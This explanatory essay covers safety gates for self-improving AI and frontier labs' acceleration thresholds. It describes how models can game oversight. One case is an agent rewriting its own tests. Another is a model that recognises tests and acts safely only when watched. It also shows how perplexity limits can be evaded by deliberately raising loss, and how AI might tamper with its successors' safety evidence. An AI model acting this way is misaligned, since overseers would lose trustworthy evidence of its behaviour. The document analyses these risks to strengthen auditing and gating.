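The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once the incumbent is fixed, "better than the incumbent" is a property of this kind. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to safety and notes that it doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as its number of states. A gate can therefore always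 check whether a candidate has left a protected file unchanged, even when it can't determine what the candidate will do.

Moser and colleagues go beyond Rice's theorem by proving that even an easier task is impossible in general. No procedure can always find an improvement in a proposer's list that contains at least one, even if the procedure can read the proposer's code, because the proposer can put a self-referring candidate in the list.

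Two common changes to a gate, adding randomness and hiding its code, don't remove the problem. If a gate made random choices and erred at most a third of the time, a computer could try every possible sequence of choices and take the majority decision, which would give the perfect gate that the theorems rule out. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but the person can still be wrong.

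A designer can also give up one of the two guarantees. A gate that requires a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine's does, makes no false promotions if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

### What time limits restore

The impossibility proof puts no limit on how long a candidate may run, but a real gate stops each test after a set time. Moser and colleagues show that this time limit makes a perfect gate possible, but only for the score within that time. The designer limits the time for each test, the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate tests the proposals in turn and promotes the first that scores higher than the incumbent. It always finishes, and it finds a higher-scoring proposal if there is one.

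The self-referring candidate fails here because it would have to run the whole gate inside its own test. If each test has a 10-minute limit and the gate tests 50 proposals, running the gate can take more than eight hours, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of promotions in which the test score rises every time and the true score falls every time. Suppose there are ten tasks with a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but always too late. Each new version solves one more task in time and gets one more task wrong:

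| Version | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too late | Wrong | All solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Neither luck nor cheating causes this decline. A cap on broken tasks, like the one in SAGE, wouldn't stop it, because the gate already counts late answers as failures. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the timing of these checks.

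### How total risk limits total progress

Many gates judge whether a change is safe from evidence that can look the same for safe and unsafe changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, studies what this costs over a long run. In the simplest case, each candidate gets an evidence score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves. The separation Δ is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. If a gate accepts a share δ of unsafe changes, it can accept at most this share of safe ones:

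Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose a run has a million steps, a separation of 1 and a total risk budget of 1, so the values of δ add up to 1 over the run. It is best to divide the budget evenly across the steps, which lets the gate accept only one in a million unsafe changes. The cut-off must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average score of unsafe changes, or 3.75 above the average score of safe ones. Even if all million candidates were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them, and those would not necessarily be improvements.

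A gate meant to run forever does worse, because it must keep some of its budget for later. Scrivens proves that the accepted share of safe changes is at most C·δ^β, where β is less than 1 and C depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose δ falls as 1/n² at step n, roughly as the Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget does. With a separation of 1, β can be 2/3, so the bound falls as 1/n^(4/3) and its sum over all steps is finite. For a total budget of 1, that sum is about seven, so the gate would accept at most about seven safe changes on average, however long it ran.

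This result applies only to risk limits that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1. A limit proportional to 1/(n (ln n)²) falls more slowly but still has a finite total. With that limit and two bell curves, the expected number of accepted safe changes grows slowly but without bound. Finite risk and endless progress are therefore compatible in principle, but the ceiling of 87 for a million steps still holds.

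One way to raise that ceiling is to use a proposer that rarely suggests unsafe changes, because the budget is calculated as if every candidate were unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, the gate can accept one in every 10,000 unsafe changes and still let through only one, on average, in the whole run. It would then accept about 3,200 safe changes.

The other way is to collect more evidence. If each candidate goes through 25 independent tests, each with a separation of 1, the combined separation is 5 and the ceiling rises to about 600,000. Even in a run a million times longer, about 50 such tests per candidate would be enough for the gate to accept half of the safe changes. Adding tests that share the same blind spot doesn't increase the separation in this way.

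In Scrivens's experiments, eighteen classifiers predicted whether a changed controller would steer a simulated robot into an obstacle. Most received only the controller's weights or summaries of them, and never ran it. One classifier rejected every change after step 42, and the others kept accepting unsafe changes. In a separate comparison, two other gates could run each controller in full. Over 200 steps, they accepted 37 and 78 safe changes and no unsafe ones. This was expected, because the experiment used the same full run to define safety. Still, a promotion gate that tests its candidates is more like these two gates than like the classifiers.

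### Accepting only changes close to a safe version

Scrivens proposes to avoid the trade-off by accepting only changes within a region where every version is provably safe. Suppose a controller guides the robot along 100 fixed routes and never comes closer than a distance m to an obstacle. If changing the weights by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d, every controller within the radius

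r = m/L

also avoids the obstacles. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the radius is 0.0073. The gate only has to measure how far the weights have moved, which takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for driving the routes.

The guarantee holds only for those 100 routes, and only if L is large enough. Scrivens estimated L from trial changes and multiplied the estimate by 2.5 for safety. Scrivens also calculated stricter bounds without sampling, for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For the largest controller, the radius was only 0.00003.

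In the million-step example, such a gate would accept about 500,000 changes, against 87 for a classifier, if half of all proposals fell inside the region. That requires very small changes: for the robot controller, the typical change to each weight had to be 0.00033. The classifiers were tested on changes of 0.01, about 30 times larger. So few changes of that size would fall inside the region that the gate would accept less than one in a million steps. A classifier might not do much better, because the separation measured in three other robot tasks was below 0.1, which lowers its ceiling to under two accepted changes.

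To accept changes outside the current region, the gate has to repeat the full safety test on a new version and draw a new region around it. Scrivens tried this on a simulated robot arm with obstacles. In one of five runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, so the estimated radius must have been too large at some point. In the run reported in detail, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions, and performance stopped improving after the sixth region.

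The results of a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, depend heavily on the definition of "safe". A version counted as safe if its perplexity on held-out text stayed below 32.6, twice its value after training. This meant it still had to predict text reasonably well, but the test didn't measure harmful behaviour. All 50 random changes inside the region met this standard, but so did 92 of the 100 outside it, so the gate accepted only 35% of the safe changes.

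The accepted changes also had almost no effect, since none raised perplexity by more than about 0.05. The formula gives the region a radius of 97, but the experiment capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of trained weights. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay within a distance of 97, the estimate of L was too low and the formula alone would have accepted those changes.

Scrivens also applied the method to 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B, testing the model with ten adversarial prompts each time it left its region. The model passed all 42 tests. However, a region is only as reliable as the safety test at its centre. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and ended the run unsafe by the experiment's own standard, although 75.5% of the steps had fallen inside a region.

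Proofs can cover larger changes if the designer can write down exactly what a correct program must do. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a system built only from operations already proved to be aligned can be aligned by design. *SEVerA* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents. A language model writes agent programs in a language with a built-in verifier, such as Dafny, and the system keeps only programs that provably meet the user's specification, whatever the weights of the models they call.

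In mathematics, the specification is the statement to be proved. The agent in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) may rewrite its own workflow and tools, but a problem counts as solved only if a trusted copy of the proof checker Lean accepts the proof.

These guarantees apply only to properties in the specification. They are also hard to apply to the process that produces improvements. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that existing proofs in robotics cover specified kinds of update to a robot's model and controller, but not arbitrary changes to its improvement procedure.

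### Checking the gate's own rules

A gate's decision rules are usually far simpler than the candidates it judges, so a computer can check them completely. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, does this for Antahkarana, software that runs AI agents and can improve itself. Its gate has to follow five rules:

- Promote a candidate only for a verified gain, never for a tie, and only if it has passed adversarial tests.
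- Never let the improvement process edit the gate's criteria.
- Keep every promotion reversible in one step.
- Never promote a candidate on the basis of old tests alone.
- Judge by externally verified correctness, never by the model's stated confidence.

Soni's checker tests all 72 possible inputs to a small model of the gate and finds no violation of the five rules. It also catches all five deliberately broken versions, one for each rule. This second test matters because a faulty checker might approve everything.

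The check verifies the gate's logic, but not the candidate or the tests. It shows that the gate decides correctly if its inputs are true, such as a report that a candidate has made a verified gain. If the repair company's agent rewrites its tests so that they pass, the evaluator reports a gain, and a gate with verified rules still promotes the agent. The check would also have missed the Infinity Machine's reversed scoring range for sorting networks, because that error was in the score.

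Soni also tried the gate on a real model. In one run, the model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. A single run can't establish the gate's error rates, and Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests.

Checking the rules is still worthwhile because it takes little computation and catches real mistakes, such as a gate that accepts ties. The running code must also match the model that the checker examined. For the part of Antahkarana that controls agents' actions, Soni tests this by replaying execution records through the model, and a mismatch blocks the release.

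### Using the theorems in practice

These theorems describe the worst case, not how often a real gate will fail. The candidate in the impossibility proof must run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict calls for. None of the searches described above is known to have produced such a candidate, and a time limit blocks the exact construction. A more realistic danger is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it. A time limit doesn't prevent this, because recognising a test may take very little computation.

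The chain of falling true scores is artificial too, since few real incumbents solve every task but only after the time limit. But a search could lower true scores in the same way without any intent to cheat, for instance by promoting a repair agent that skips its final checks to finish on time. Occasionally testing successors with a much longer limit, against both the original version and the incumbent, would expose this.

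Scrivens's ceiling matters most in very long runs where the gate relies on weak evidence throughout. With the same risk budget and separation, the gate could accept about 9% of safe changes in a run of 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01% in a run of a million steps. A team can therefore set the number of candidates in advance and plan more tests per candidate for a longer run.

Restricting what a candidate may change, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs, makes stronger guarantees possible, because the impossibility proof assumes unrestricted programs. Antahkarana can automatically make its own safety policy stricter, but a person must approve any change that loosens it. Such restrictions also prevent the search from finding improvements that lie outside them.

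## Gating frontier models that AI helped to build

A search over programs can promote a candidate in seconds. When a company trains a new frontier model, people decide separately whether its staff may use the model, whether customers may, and whether it may help build the next one. They use written arguments, staff surveys and forecasts alongside test scores.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names several danger thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. For each threshold, it lists the protections Anthropic plans to adopt and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes system cards for new models and risk reports that outside experts review. Few of the thresholds have a numerical cut-off, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model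 has crossed one.

The stricter measures are not binding. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Internal use needs a gate as much as public release does. Anthropic warns in the policy that models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their successors' safety. A check just before release comes too late to prevent either. Some decisions therefore apply to unreleased models. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training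 and evaluation of its top models in September 2026.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has released several figures on Claude's part in its work:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | 80% |
| Code merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, relative to 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Share of model research and development that Claude leads, September 2026 | 26% |

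Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt under human supervision. In the same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

These figures count activity, and more code does not mean equally more research. Thomas Kwa estimated the effect on output in a July note for the evaluation group METR (2026). One of his models treats research output as

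R = C^β × N^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is a half and C rises eightfold while N stays the same, output rises by √8, or 2.8 times. If β is a third, it only doubles. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful when code takes so little effort to produce. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

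### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

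METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
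| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

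Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that such benchmarks consist of questions a computer can mark, and that developers now train models on this kind of question. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did badly, often because they persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so the two findings are compatible. Faster progress on such tasks can still speed up AI research, since much of that work is programming, but choosing what to investigate may remain a bottleneck.

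Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster.

### What the policies count as dangerous acceleration

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

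Doubling the pace here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. Doubling the pace is harder than doubling researchers' output, because progress also depends on inputs such as computing power. Some readers had confused the two, and Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026.

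OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also cover AI-driven research. The table gives their 2025 versions beside Anthropic's:

| Policy | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacement of all its researchers and research engineers, or double the pace of progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, and reports with outside review |
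| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI progress well above historical rates because of a model's use | Stronger protection of model weights, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
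| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger protection, and the same review |

Only OpenAI's upper level calls for a halt, while Anthropic's threshold starts a programme of work as development continues. One of its goals, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy also recommends that developers at this stage consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, which is hard to do when the same systems do much of the analysis.

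### Why Anthropic acted on a forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the doubling threshold. The determination appeared in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its planned sale of shares. Anthropic based the determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling.

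The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated one day earlier and gave the opposite verdict on that model, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A test result could not settle the question, as METR's figures show. The threshold is a factor of 2, and METR's main estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one (1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9), and the current pace would be only 1.6 times that. The same calculation with the top of the interval gives 2.1, which is above the threshold.

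A danger threshold should use the high estimate, so this uncertainty was a reason to act. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Waiting also becomes riskier as progress speeds up. Suppose progress doubles in speed in January and the trend becomes clear only after six months of new models. By July the company has made a year's progress at the old pace, and the resulting models are already helping to build the next ones. The delay is longer for anyone outside the company. Mowshowitz notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 when METR's analysis added recent internal models. Eight days before its announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

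Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast the way METR could recalculate a benchmark trend. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Forecasts in this field have also been poor. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a requirement to show a fixed safety buffer before the next threshold because it couldn't confidently predict, with the techniques it had, how far away that threshold was.

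A company's incentives are also mixed. Meeting a danger threshold normally only burdens a company, but one that is about to sell shares may also benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up. The law also requires it to disclose risks to them. None of this shows that the forecast is wrong, but an outside reviewer should see the reasoning behind it.

A forecast is most useful if it triggers precautions that the company can reverse. If the expected acceleration doesn't happen, Anthropic will have spent money on security and logging that it would probably have needed later anyway. A false alarm that stopped all research for a year would be harder to justify to the people paying for it.

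### Low risk on weak evidence

Much can depend on wording when an estimate is near a threshold, as Anthropic's August risk report shows. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the factor plausibly exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

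METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR found the risk low but was concerned that misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected, and called for deeper analysis.

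METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted it because its own tests and other evidence showed that the model could not automate research.

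Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not show that it was. An argument from limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve, and METR's estimate implies that they are improving faster than before. A developer that relies on such an argument needs working safeguards before the argument fails. A series of harmless models can't show whether the developer's methods would have caught a dangerous one.

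### When models reach the top of a test

Capability tests lose much of their value once they are saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum. A saturated test can't separate a strong model from a much stronger one. Capability indices commonly assume that the score p rises with ability θ along an S-shaped curve,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply it separates models. The information that each problem gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, so a test near its ceiling needs about 13 times as many problems to measure a difference in ability equally well. Making every problem harder usually works better than adding more problems of the same kind.

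Saturation causes different errors in performance gates and danger thresholds. A performance gate will miss real improvements because the incumbent already scores near the maximum, so a better model can't score much higher. With a danger threshold, developers can no longer use the test to rule out a hazard. If every new model passes, the score doesn't show how close a model is to the next dangerous level.

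Tests of AI research ability already have this problem. A forum comment by wunan cites an early-2026 Anthropic system card in which all such tests were close to saturation. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had become difficult to show that a model had not reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

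Staff surveys are a poor replacement for saturated tests because they are less precise and may be biased. In the survey described in the forum comment, the heaviest users of AI reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. The commenter doubted these figures because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

### When models recognise a test

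A harder test doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic concedes in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". According to PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns in its March review was that awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

A serious fault can go undetected even if a model recognises only some of its tests. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In an audit of 300 situations, it would treat only 30 as real, and the chance that it behaves well in all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. An audit with no failures would normally support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but the true rate in use is 5%. Adding more tests would help only if the model fails to recognise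 some of them.

The opposite mistake, treating a real system as part of a test, is also dangerous because the model may act more recklessly than it otherwise would.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in use. Reviewers can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to the score, because they don't know the direction of the error. Records of ordinary use are a useful check because they show behaviour in situations that nobody designed as a test. But they rarely include the high-stakes situations that matter most, so they can't replace deliberate tests. Isolating the test environment is also essential, so that a model that believes everything is simulated can't reach a real system.

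### OpenAI's case for a limit based on perplexity

With individual benchmarks wearing out, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more basic measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token (word or word fragment) that actually comes next, its perplexity over N tokens is

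exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, and lower is better for both. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

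OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki mainly argues that most other training methods draw on the general ability a model gains in pretraining, so a measure of pretraining captures the underlying trend. Perplexity also has no perfect score that every good model eventually reaches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter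 who prefers a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using it more efficiently.

Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, and leave out advances after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

### Anthropic's reply and the problem of gaming

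Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he argues that a limit based on loss would miss too much and be easy to game.

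A limit based on loss mainly misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports, from Kaplan's figures, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit based on loss would treat them the same. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

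Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that carries over to the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would move effort into the later stages. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

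Gaming a danger threshold means making a model look weaker, which is easy with perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite. A less obvious version would also work. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 1% of the text, its loss would rise by up to 0.14, more than half of the fall from 0.99 to 0.76, and it might be just as useful for other work.

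Changing how the model divides text into tokens can also shift the score. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 1,000 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 1.0. If a new scheme divides the same passage into 800 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.25, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would remove this effect.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily make a shared test set, which would solve the problem of comparing companies. A danger threshold reverses the usual incentive to train on test data, because doing so would lower a company's loss and bring it closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues also recommend competent auditors who can read the training code and give a model extra training to reveal abilities the company has hidden.

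They worry more that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the cap was in force. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, the stored-up improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability. They would therefore limit work on pretraining algorithms too. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and could be amended later. OpenAI's essays name no such party, while Kaplan's reply includes evaluators who work inside the companies.

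Pachocki also wanted perplexity combined with other measurements, so the two companies agree on more than the dispute suggests. The evidence supports using perplexity as one condition among several, and the GPT-4o and o1 figures are a strong reason not to make it the only one. It is also easy to make a model look weak, which is a strong reason not to let each company measure its own models.

### Where to draw the line on self-improvement

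Any limit on recursive self-improvement also needs a definition of it, and developers don't agree on one. Fortune reports that some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only AI that works on improving them fully autonomously. The industry met the broad definition years ago, when researchers began using one generation of models to write code for the next. A company could automate nearly all its research without meeting the narrow definition if a person still approved each step.

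The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has started a project on this question. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A threshold based on configuration would depend, for example, on whether an agent can edit its own improvement procedure, start training runs or promote a successor without human approval.

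A threshold based on a system's configuration has practical advantages over a capability score. An auditor can check permissions and code before a run starts, a model can't change the result by underperforming, and the test can't saturate. But configuration alone is too crude a measure of danger. Karpathy's agent and a frontier company's research agents might have the same permissions, although Karpathy's tunes a very small model and the company's could produce the next frontier model. A useful rule would also have to account for how capable the system is, so it would still need a capability measure that works.
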